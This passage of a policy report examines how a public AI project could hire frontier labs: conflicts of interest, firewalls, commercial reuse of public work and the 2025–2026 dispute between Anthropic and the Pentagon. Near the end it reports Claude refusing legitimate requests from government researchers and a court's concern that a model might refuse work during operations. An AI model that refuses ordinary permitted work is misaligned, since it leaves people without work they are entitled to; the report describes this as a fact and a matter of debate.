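The company will charge for these rights, particularly the license for its base model. The project should ask bidders to price them before it chooses a lab, while it can still turn to a competitor.

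## Conflicts of interest when a contractor also sells commercially

A contract can give a project the weights and code, but officials will still depend on the lab's advice about what a model can do and whether it is safe. A lab that sells its own models has a commercial interest in the answers. Supporters of hiring the labs think rules can keep that interest from biasing the public work, while supporters of public ownership expect bias whatever the rules are.

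### Three kinds of conflict

An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* names three kinds that American case law recognizes: biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity.

**Biased ground rules** arise when a contractor helps write the rules of a competition it may enter. Suppose a lab writes the project's safety standard. If the lab's model scores 92 on a test of resistance to misuse and the nearest rival scores 85, the lab could propose a pass mark of 90. The lab could do this without being dishonest, because engineers tend to prefer the tests they already use.

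**Unequal access to information** means a contractor learns something on a public job that helps it compete elsewhere. If the project hires a lab to inspect a rival's model, the lab might receive the model's weights. It could then look for weaknesses to mention to customers, or train its own model on the rival model's answers.

**Impaired objectivity** means that a contractor has a stake in the result of its own judgment. A lab that evaluates its own model has an incentive to understate serious faults, because finding one could delay its fee from the project or force it to withdraw a commercial product that shares the fault. A lab that evaluates a competitor's model has an incentive to exaggerate what it finds.

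### Ramo-Wooldridge and the missile program

In February 1954, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the US Air Force to reorganize its work on long-range missiles. The aircraft manufacturer Convair was developing the Atlas missile, and the committee wanted an exceptional group of scientists and engineers to direct the whole program. The Air Force did not have enough such people, so it turned to a small company, Ramo-Wooldridge. Simon Ramo told NASA (1999) that he and Dean Wooldridge had just founded the company, after leading the buildup of Hughes Aircraft.

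According to the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960), the Air Force made Ramo-Wooldridge responsible in September 1954 for systems engineering (making all the parts of the missile work together) and for directing the manufacturers' technical work. In return, the company could not develop or produce the missile or any of its components. The program's commander argued that a new company with no motive to produce or sell missiles would be technically objective. He also thought that the older aircraft companies would struggle to attract leading scientists.

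According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), as a further safeguard the Air Force kept Ramo-Wooldridge's staff off the committees that evaluated manufacturers' bids, though the staff helped to list qualified companies and gave technical advice on the bids.

Even so, the company saw far more of the program than any manufacturer did. It could hardly have directed the program without knowing about all the parts, because a problem in one could affect the others. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of a turbopump that vibrated more than its specification allowed, which could force design changes in the engines, the structure and even the warhead.

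After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Ramo-Wooldridge moved its missile work into a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL). In 1958 the parent merged with Thompson Products, a maker of aircraft and car parts, to form the company later known as TRW, so a manufacturer now owned the firm that directed the Air Force's missile contractors.

STL helped evaluate other companies' bids and held what Astronautics Now quotes as "an intimate and privileged position". Members of Congress asked whether a for-profit company should have such a role. TRW kept internal barriers between itself and STL, but critics still accused it of having an unfair advantage. TRW was also dissatisfied because the restrictions limited the hardware contracts it could seek.

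These accusations do not prove that TRW misused what STL knew, and competing manufacturers had their own reasons to make them. GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) criticized the Air Force for delays and for flying Thor missiles more than a year before testing a complete one on the ground. None of its five main findings concerned a conflict of interest, but the Air Force had refused to show Congress's auditors basic records, so the report doesn't clear TRW either.

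### The Aerospace Corporation

The secretary of the Air Force asked for an outside review in September 1959, the month Atlas became operational. The Air Force Management Study Committee concluded that the arrangement had worked extremely well, in both technical quality and speed. But STL had grown far beyond the original plan. Many people feared that it would become an "arsenal", a government-backed organization that developed and produced weapons itself. The committee thought STL might also restrict competition between technical ideas.

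Some committee members also had possible conflicts of interest. One worked for Hughes Aircraft, which Ramo and Wooldridge had left, and another came from the aviation company Bendix.

The committee recommended dividing STL's work. The Air Force would still need a private organization to help it plan new systems, sketch initial designs, evaluate bids and monitor progress. The committee said this organization had to be "basically non-competitive" in experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as in production. Competing companies could eventually take over the detailed direction of individual missile programs. The committee thought this could happen soon for Thor and Atlas, but probably not for some time for Titan and Minuteman.

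The nonprofit Aerospace Corporation opened in June 1960 to advise the government without competing with the companies that build hardware. It still advises the US Space Force and the agency that runs America's spy satellites, and it has more than 4,500 employees. Its survival shows that an adviser can recruit engineers without selling hardware.

A nonprofit contractor can still have a conflict of interest. It may want a larger budget and more staff, so it could recommend work that it would then carry out. According to notes attached to the committee's report, only the Air Force could control a nonprofit's growth, by limiting the work it assigned. GAO recommended that the Air Force develop its own ability to direct the missile program.

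### The American rule in 2026

Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (March 2026 version) sets out how officials should identify, evaluate and resolve organizational conflicts of interest. One of its rules closely matches the original terms for Ramo-Wooldridge. A company that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for developing or producing it, cannot supply that system or its major components. Under this rule, a lab that the project paid only to direct other labs' training could not also supply the finished model.

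The regulation is more lenient toward companies that develop a system themselves. It treats their advantage in producing the system later as unavoidable rather than unfair. A lab that trained a model for the project could therefore usually compete to run or improve it. Agency heads can also waive the conflict rules when they judge that applying them would not be in the government's interest.

In 2021 regulators withdrew a proposed reform of the rules on organizational conflicts of interest, partly because the proposal was so old. In 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which ordered regulators to write clearer definitions and examples. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would move the rules on these conflicts to a new subpart, 3.12.

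The wider rewrite of procurement rules has not finished this work. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the rewritten Part 3 left out the 2025 proposal, which regulators planned to address separately. Regulators issued further proposals in June 2026, and the summary of Part 3 in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) mentions the personal conflicts of contractors' employees but not organizational conflicts.

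Under its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, the Department of Defense also uses an interim replacement for Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules. A lab would need to check the interim text before signing a military contract. A project that used an other transaction agreement would have to negotiate its own conflict terms, and one run by several governments would probably have to do the same.

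### Remedies from disclosure to a noncompeting operator

The main remedies, from mildest to most severe, would work as follows for an AI lab:

| Remedy | What the lab would do | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the products, customers and investors that could affect its advice | Warns officials about all three conflicts | Officials may not know how far to discount the advice |
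| Firewall | Give the public work its own staff, files and computers | Unequal access to information | People remember what they learn, and senior managers may oversee both sides |
| Separate subsidiary | Put the work in a company with its own board and employees | Unequal access and, to a lesser extent, impaired objectivity | The parent still gains from favorable decisions |
| Ban on follow-on work | Stay out of later competitions that its advice could affect | Biased ground rules | The lab may refuse the advisory work |
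| Nonprofit operator barred from competing | Leave the work to an organization with no products of its own | All three conflicts | The operator must recruit without offering shares |

How much a lab would lose from a ban on follow-on work depends on the ban's scope. Dubach estimates that Anthropic earns 2 percent of its sales from governments. Suppose a lab with the same share and sales of $3 billion a month wrote the project's safety standard. A one-year ban on selling to governments would lose it about $720 million in sales, while a ban on all sales would lose it $36 billion. The lab could afford the narrow ban if the project paid well, but that ban would not stop it from writing a standard that helped its commercial models.

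A separate subsidiary is effective only if its researchers' pay doesn't depend on the parent's value. If they hold shares in the parent, they will lose money when they fail one of its models. The project could require the subsidiary to pay them in cash, though critics of TRW still objected to the position of STL, its separate subsidiary.

### Do firewalls hold?

A firewall separates people, information and systems inside a company. The project can test parts of it. Public engineers could try to open restricted files from a commercial employee's account, or put a different harmless error in each copy of a secret document and watch for those errors elsewhere. They cannot easily detect employees sharing restricted information in conversation.

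The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people behind the firewall. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something important in a year, a team of 20 would have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak, and a team of 100 would have a 63 percent chance.

McKinsey, a consulting firm, worked for both the US drug regulator and makers of opioids. In 2022 a House committee found that at least 22 of its consultants had worked for both sides on related topics, some of them at the same time. The case shows how little separation a company may maintain, but it does not show how often well-built firewalls fail, because consultants who serve both sides are not behind a firewall. Known cases are also a poor guide to the failure rate, since most successful leaks would never come to light.

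Even a perfect firewall would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators who never speak to the sales department still know which company pays them. When losing bidders challenge a contract, GAO has accepted firewalls as a remedy for unequal access to information but treats them as largely irrelevant to impaired objectivity.

### A frontier lab behind a firewall

Frontier labs would find it unusually hard to build a firewall between their public and commercial work because the two would share computers, code and staff. The computers are the easiest to divide. Separate storage, accounts and administrators would protect the project's weights fairly well.

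Shared training code is harder to separate. If an engineer fixed a fault in the project's copy, the commercial team would want the same fix. The parties could keep two copies and have a public engineer approve each transfer, but the copies would diverge and every improvement would take longer to reach the other side. The parties would also have to decide who owns each improvement.

The firewall would also have to cover the lab's AI systems. Claude models write most of Anthropic's code, so a commercial version of Claude that helped with the project might leave secret material in its logs. If the company later trained on those logs, the next commercial model could reproduce some of it. The project would need its own copy of the coding model, running on machines whose data the commercial side could not read.

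The knowledge researchers carry in their heads is the hardest to control. Suppose a researcher on the project learns that a particular change prevents large training runs from collapsing. She can hand back every document before she rejoins the commercial team and still remember the result. She may use it without telling anyone, by skipping an experiment she knows will fail. The project could not easily prove a breach, because the commercial team might have found the same answer by itself.

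A waiting period would reduce the value of what people remember. If a method is useful for only a year, a researcher who spends that year away from commercial training will bring little useful knowledge from the project. But the researcher's own skills would also be a year out of date.

### The cost in talent

Supporters of hiring the labs can reply that strict separation would deprive the project of the expertise it wanted to hire. A lab's researchers are valuable partly because they work on the newest commercial models. If the project forced them to choose between public and commercial work, many might choose commercial work, which pays in shares and lets them stay with their colleagues.

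The Air Force faced a similar choice in 1960. At least three members of its study committee agreed that pressures might discourage key STL staff from making a career in a noncompeting organization, and that the Air Force should not force the change in ways, or at a pace, that made the decision needlessly hard for them. The notes with the report also include suggestions that any nonprofit credit employees' past service toward their pensions and consider executive bonuses.

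This reply is convincing for the people who train models, but much weaker for those who write the safety standard, inspect rivals' weights or decide whether a model passes. The project could hire a commercial lab for the training, accept that some general know-how would leak, and give the other jobs to public engineers or a noncompeting nonprofit. This would follow the committee's division between advising the Air Force and directing the detailed work.

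Many of the reviewers would come from the labs. The project should require them to sell their shares, and should pay them to wait before returning to the industry. If 20 reviewers left each year and each received $2 million to wait a year, this would cost $40 million a year. A one-year wait would protect a rival's release plans, but perhaps not a fundamental discovery about how to train models.

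## What contractors have carried from public programs into their own markets

Some of what a lab learns on public work will reach its commercial products, even if the project carefully separates the two. Some people think this should be encouraged because it creates new industries, while others see it as a transfer of public money to shareholders. Three American companies turned military work of the 1950s into civilian products, and their histories provide evidence for both views.

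### Westinghouse's reactors

The government paid for nearly all of Westinghouse's early reactor work. The company developed a pressurized-water reactor for the submarine Nautilus under Naval Reactors' supervision. The Atomic Energy Commission then had Westinghouse build a civilian version at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in December 1957. The commission owned the reactor. The local utility, Duquesne Light, provided the site and turbine plant and contributed $5 million toward the reactor.

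Westinghouse took the basic design and a trained team of engineers into the civilian market. It sold reactors to American utilities and licensed the design abroad, including to Framatome, which built France's pressurized-water reactors. The government also got the civilian nuclear industry it wanted.

### Boeing's tanker and airliner

Boeing paid for its first jet transport itself. In 1952 the company committed $16 million to a prototype called the Dash 80, according to Boeing's *KC-135 marks 70 years in flight* (2026). Boeing says in another company history that this was nearly all its profit since the end of the Second World War. The company had no guaranteed buyer. It intended the aircraft from the start as both a military tanker and an airliner, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*.

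In November 1953 the Air Force's bomber command asked for 200 jet tankers. According to Air Mobility Command, Lockheed and Douglas offered only paper designs, while Boeing had an aircraft that first flew in July 1954. The Air Force soon bought 29 tankers from Boeing, the first of several hundred. Boeing's prototype also led to the 707, the first commercially successful jet airliner.

The 707 drew on more than the $16 million. Boeing had learned to build large jets on the B-47 and B-52 bombers at public expense, and the tanker orders gave it steady work while it looked for airline customers. However, This Day in Aviation, an enthusiasts' site, describes the 707 and the tanker as similar in appearance but structurally different, so the airliner needed engineering of its own.

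Contractors can also use public money to develop commercial products by charging the Pentagon for part of the cost of their general research. Pratt & Whitney devoted more than half of this research to an engine for the Boeing 747 and DC-10 airliners, according to GAO's *Independent Research and Development Allocations Should Not Absorb Costs of Commercial Development*. An AI project could prevent this by defining in the contract which research it would pay for.

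### IBM's reservation system

SAGE was a computer network that tracked aircraft approaching North America and guided interceptors toward them. In October 1952 IBM received its first subcontract, to turn an experimental computer called Whirlwind into a machine for the network. The cost of SAGE is uncertain, but *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, gives an unofficial estimate of $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars. The aviation magazine Airways reports that SAGE provided 80 percent of IBM's computing revenue from 1952 to 1955.

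Work on SAGE, the US air defense system, taught IBM how to build systems that answer requests as they arrive, at a time when most computers processed jobs in batches. A chance meeting on a flight in 1953 between an IBM salesman and the president of American Airlines led to SABRE, a system for booking seats. SAGE inspired SABRE's design, but SABRE ran on two of IBM's ordinary mainframes, according to the Computer History Museum's *Mainframes in Daily Life*.

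SABRE was in operation by 1964. By IBM's account, it soon handled 7,500 reservations an hour and cut the average time for each from 90 minutes to several seconds. Other airlines followed, and many turned to IBM. But some airlines had already used another company's electronic reservation equipment in the late 1950s. SAGE therefore probably gave IBM an advantage in a market that would have developed anyway.

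| Company | What the public paid for | What the company reused | Who gained commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Naval reactor development and most of the Shippingport reactor | The reactor design and its engineers' experience | Westinghouse, its licensees and utilities |
| Boeing | Earlier bombers and the tanker orders, but not the $16 million prototype | Experience with large jets | Boeing, airlines and passengers |
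| IBM | SAGE computers and their development | Knowledge of real-time computing | IBM, American Airlines and later other airlines |

### How military money can fix a market on one design

Public funding can give a company an advantage even when its product is not the best. Most of the world's power reactors, including Westinghouse's, use ordinary water, also called light water. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, and attributes its dominance largely to its early adoption and heavy development for the US Navy. Light water had a long lead by the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market.

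The lead matters because builders learn from each plant. Suppose every doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 10 percent. The first plant of design A costs $110 million and the first of design B costs $100 million. If the military pays for eight plants of design A, the eighth costs about $80 million. A utility would then choose A over a first plant of design B, and each new order would increase A's cost advantage, even though B's eighth plant would have cost only about $73 million.

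The Navy needed a compact, reliable engine for a submarine, which is a different goal from producing cheap electricity on land. Like Cowan, Nuclear Engineering International attributes the choice of reactor to factors largely outside the technology. It adds that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

It is hard to show that a losing design would have been better, because nobody built enough plants of it to find out. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades and still chose a pressurized-water design for its Sizewell B plant, but by then pressurized water had the advantage of long experience abroad. Cowan's case is therefore stronger as an explanation of how a market can settle early on one design than as proof that the reactor market chose the wrong one.

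### The effect of defense research on private research

The best evidence for the benefits comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025). The paper uses data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France to test whether companies spent more or less of their own money on research after the government increased its research spending.

Governments might favor industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists instead used predicted changes in defense research spending. If aerospace usually receives a fifth of a country's military research budget, a general increase in that budget will raise aerospace funding even if the industry's prospects have not changed. Such increases are closer to an experiment because military budgets depend heavily on wars and politics.

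Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. If the government was spending $1 billion on research in an industry and companies were spending $2 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $100 million to $120 million of private money. The extra private research also raised productivity. Private research in the same industry rose in other countries too.

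These averages do not show what would happen if governments restricted reuse, because the economists compared amounts of funding, not contract terms. In AI, some of the extra private spending might only raise the pay of the few people who can train frontier models. The effect abroad also has a downside, since a project meant to keep a lead over rival countries might encourage their labs.

### How states have claimed a share

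A government can reduce the transfer to shareholders without forbidding reuse. A royalty-free license lets the government use an invention without paying again, but brings in no money when the company sells to others. A price commitment requires the company to offer the public a fair or favorable price. In 1989 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring reasonable prices from companies that joined its research, but it dropped the requirement in 1995 because companies were avoiding the partnerships.

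The Pentagon went further and charged for sales to other customers. It introduced recoupment charges in the 1960s to share the cost of developing weapons with allies. Under the method that GAO's *Military Exports* (1995) describes, the charge is:

charge per unit = one-time development and production costs ÷ total units expected

If a missile has $500 million of one-time costs and officials expect to build 10,000, a foreign buyer pays an extra $50,000 for each one. If the manufacturer sells more or fewer than expected, the charge doesn't match each missile's actual share of those costs. Across 68 weapons, the charge averaged 5.18 percent of the acquisition cost but ranged from 0.07 to almost 16 percent. France, Germany and Britain used a flat percentage levy instead, which is simpler but less closely related to what the state spent on each weapon.

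Supporters of the charges told GAO that taxpayers should not subsidize the arms industry, and some hoped that higher prices would slow the spread of weapons. Industry representatives replied that lost exports would raise the price of each weapon for the American military.

In June 1992 President George H. W. Bush abolished most of the fees that companies owed the government on products using military technology, including civilian spinoffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Defense Procurement Reforms* (1992) compared the fees to a sales tax on American companies alone. A company that adapted a cockpit display for car dashboards, for example, would have owed one. Companies also had to track which products used military technology, and this discouraged them from combining military and commercial work.

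The industry estimated that paperwork for the fees cost it more than $40 million a year. The Pentagon collected about $74 million a year in fees on contractors' direct sales in fiscal 1990 to 1992, so if the estimate was right, the paperwork cost more than half of what the fees raised. The industry had a reason to exaggerate. Its trade association had sought the change for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Moves to Give Break to Defense Firms* (1992).

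Federal law still required charges on government-to-government sales of major weapons, but officials could waive them for some buyers and usually did. From fiscal 2012 to 2017, the Pentagon approved 810 of 813 waiver requests, Inside Defense reports. The waivers were worth nearly $16 billion, and GAO found that officials had put the benefits of sales ahead of recovering costs.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Foreign Military Sales Cases* (2025) now requires buyers to pay 5 percent of the development costs that officials would otherwise have waived. The charge applies to waiver requests submitted from July 1, 2025. At the average rate GAO calculated in 1995, it would add only about a quarter of 1 percent to a weapon's price.

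### Why reuse is different in AI

In the older cases, a company had to build a second product before it could sell what it had learned. IBM took about 12 years to go from its first SAGE subcontract to a working SABRE. A frontier lab could put the project's weights on its commercial servers within days, or use a new training method in its next run.

The right to reuse public work could be worth far more than the fee. If a method cut computing costs by 10 percent, a lab that spent as much as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 would save about $1.8 billion a year, more than 20 times the $80 million fee in the earlier training-run example. A project that lets a lab keep such methods should pay it less or ask for something in return.

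SABRE gave airlines no weapons capability, but a dangerous capability could spread by the same route. Suppose the project trains a model to find faults in power station software so that engineers can repair them. If a lab used the same training in its commercial model, it could also be selling attackers a way to find those faults.

Lock-in could happen faster too. If the project chose one type of model because it was quick to train or suited military work, other companies might copy it and adapt their chips and software to it. A type that was easier to inspect might never catch up. The project could reduce this risk by paying for a smaller training run with a second type, as the Navy did when it tried a liquid-metal reactor alongside its pressurized-water one.

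### Ban, permission or levy

The project could forbid all reuse, allow it case by case, or allow it freely in exchange for money:

| Policy | Effect on dangerous capabilities | Effect on the lab | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Blocks deliberate copying, but not what staff remember | Gives it a strong reason to refuse the work or demand a high fee | No commercial benefit |
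| Release by permission | Stops those that reviewers recognize | Delays its products and makes their value harder to predict | Useful products, and payment if the contract requires it |
| Free reuse with a levy | Lets them spread if the lab pays | Gives it an incentive to reuse public work, if the levy is low | A share of sales |

A ban on commercial reuse makes most sense for weights trained on secret material. If it covered every improvement in training, it would eliminate most of the wider benefit, and officials could not stop researchers from using what they remember.

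A levy would also be hard to set. If a lab with sales of $3 billion a month used the cost-saving method in all its products, a 5 percent levy would cost it $1.8 billion a year, which is the entire saving. The lab would gain nothing from the method and might claim to have used a different one. Officials would then have to trace ideas through its code, the kind of tracking American defense companies complained about. A lower fee or a fixed annual payment would give the public a share without this problem.

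Permission is the only one of the three policies that separates useful results from dangerous ones. The lab would list each method, piece of code or set of weights it wanted to use. Public engineers could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and test both for abilities the project restricts. They might have 30 days to object to an ordinary efficiency improvement, while weights trained on public work would always need explicit approval. The tests could miss dangers that appear only in larger models, so the project should be able to withdraw its approval.

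Reviewers would face pressure to approve almost everything, as Pentagon officials did with waivers, so the project should leave these decisions, like safety inspections, to people who are not responsible for the training schedule.

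## AI companies' contracts with American defense and energy agencies, 2024–2026

Frontier labs already work for the US government, but none of their published agreements pays for building a new frontier model. Most help agencies use models the labs have already trained. These agreements are still the best evidence on whether labs and officials will accept each other's terms. Four labs signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025, and by February 2026 one of them was in open conflict with the Pentagon over how the military could use its model.

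### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, often through other companies. Palantir, for example, built Claude into software it supplied for classified networks.

In June 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded agreements of the same value to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The office wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for a range of military and administrative work.

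Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, a type of deal that falls outside most standard procurement rules. The company was to find out where AI would help the Pentagon most, build trial applications fine-tuned on military data, and help officials anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. The Pentagon was mainly paying for help in adopting a commercial product, and nothing in Anthropic's description gives officials a say in how the company trains its next general model.

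The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon might not exercise all its options, according to Breaking Defense. Even the full amount would cover only about four days of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

### The demand for all lawful uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the conditions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

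Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. Once it had supplied Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It had only a contractual promise about how the military would use the model.

In the autumn of 2025, officials wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. They told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

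Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, an objection that better models could eventually remove. It opposed mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it in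 real time to request exceptions to its bans. If so, commanders might have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in approving operations.

The dispute then escalated within a few weeks:

- **January 9, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.
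- **February 15:** The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The story inflamed the talks, according to Metz, in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*.
- **February 24:** Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans.
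- **February 26:** Amodei refused in a public statement. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.
- **February 27:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

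Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic threatened much more than a $200 million agreement. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, are also military contractors. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

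The Pentagon could simply have canceled the agreement, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Metz, thought it should have. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the formal designation, when he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were very close.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. Sam Altman later said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI also told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all labs the same terms.

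OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the agreement's main wording. (The Trump administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The company added the current surveillance language on March 2, after critics found the first version too weak.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
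| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model will not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI, through the cloud |
| Technical safeguards | What the model learned in training, and limited monitoring that Anthropic cannot see | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates, with cleared OpenAI staff involved |

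The term on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's ban. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves officials much room to decide what is appropriate.

OpenAI argues that its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they later change. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites a directive by its date, but the sentence about directing weapons refers to Pentagon policy without a date.

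OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't provide. This argument is less convincing for a weapon that keeps a data link to the cloud. But because OpenAI runs the model itself, it is more likely than Anthropic was to notice a forbidden use.

Neither company could easily enforce its terms. Rozenshtein told Metz that a breach might not be obvious, since people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could cancel the service and sue for damages, but it could not force the government to comply. The Pentagon might collect Americans' data by accident while monitoring foreigners, and the contract would allow it to analyze that data.

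### Eight suppliers for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, nine weeks after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon said eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Michael said the military had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

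Some companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the announcement gave no date for the models to be available, so the change of supplier may have been slower than it looks. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. The Pentagon had meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon disclosed that the contracts permit "lawful operational use", but not their full terms or what it would pay. In July, Warren requested the contracts and asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon refused to offer Anthropic. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the other labs accepted the Pentagon's original demand or obtained exceptions.

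### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing the California court's decision.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
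|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on purchasing across the federal government |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive | Necessary, and the government had not shown one | Not necessary |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon removed Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
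| Fair procedure | The government should have heard Anthropic first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims; the wider bans fell | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had dropped most of its original argument. It no longer claimed that Anthropic had a secret way into models already in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. It still claimed that officials could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin also thought it inconsistent to call Anthropic a saboteur days after threatening to compel its services as essential. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier, and her earlier injunction had left it free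 to stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks amounts to manipulating the product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but feared that a model might refuse to work during a military operation.

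According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have found the designation unlawful because she thought the second law required malicious intent, as the first did.

The rulings on the two laws are compatible because the laws use different words, but the findings about retaliation are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and made it depend on a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But the ban on all business with Anthropic went far beyond protecting military systems, and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in his announcement. Both facts support Lin's finding.

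The D.C. Circuit also relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers at a government agency. According to the California court, that agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The refusals show that a safety rule can obstruct legitimate public work, but they are weak evidence that the military's version would fail in combat.

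Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could apply to many other contractors, such as a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. It might even apply to OpenAI, which can update its filters and so has more control over a model in use than Anthropic had.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. On November 18, the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic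 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Public reports show no decision by the beginning of December 2026, so the September ruling still stands.

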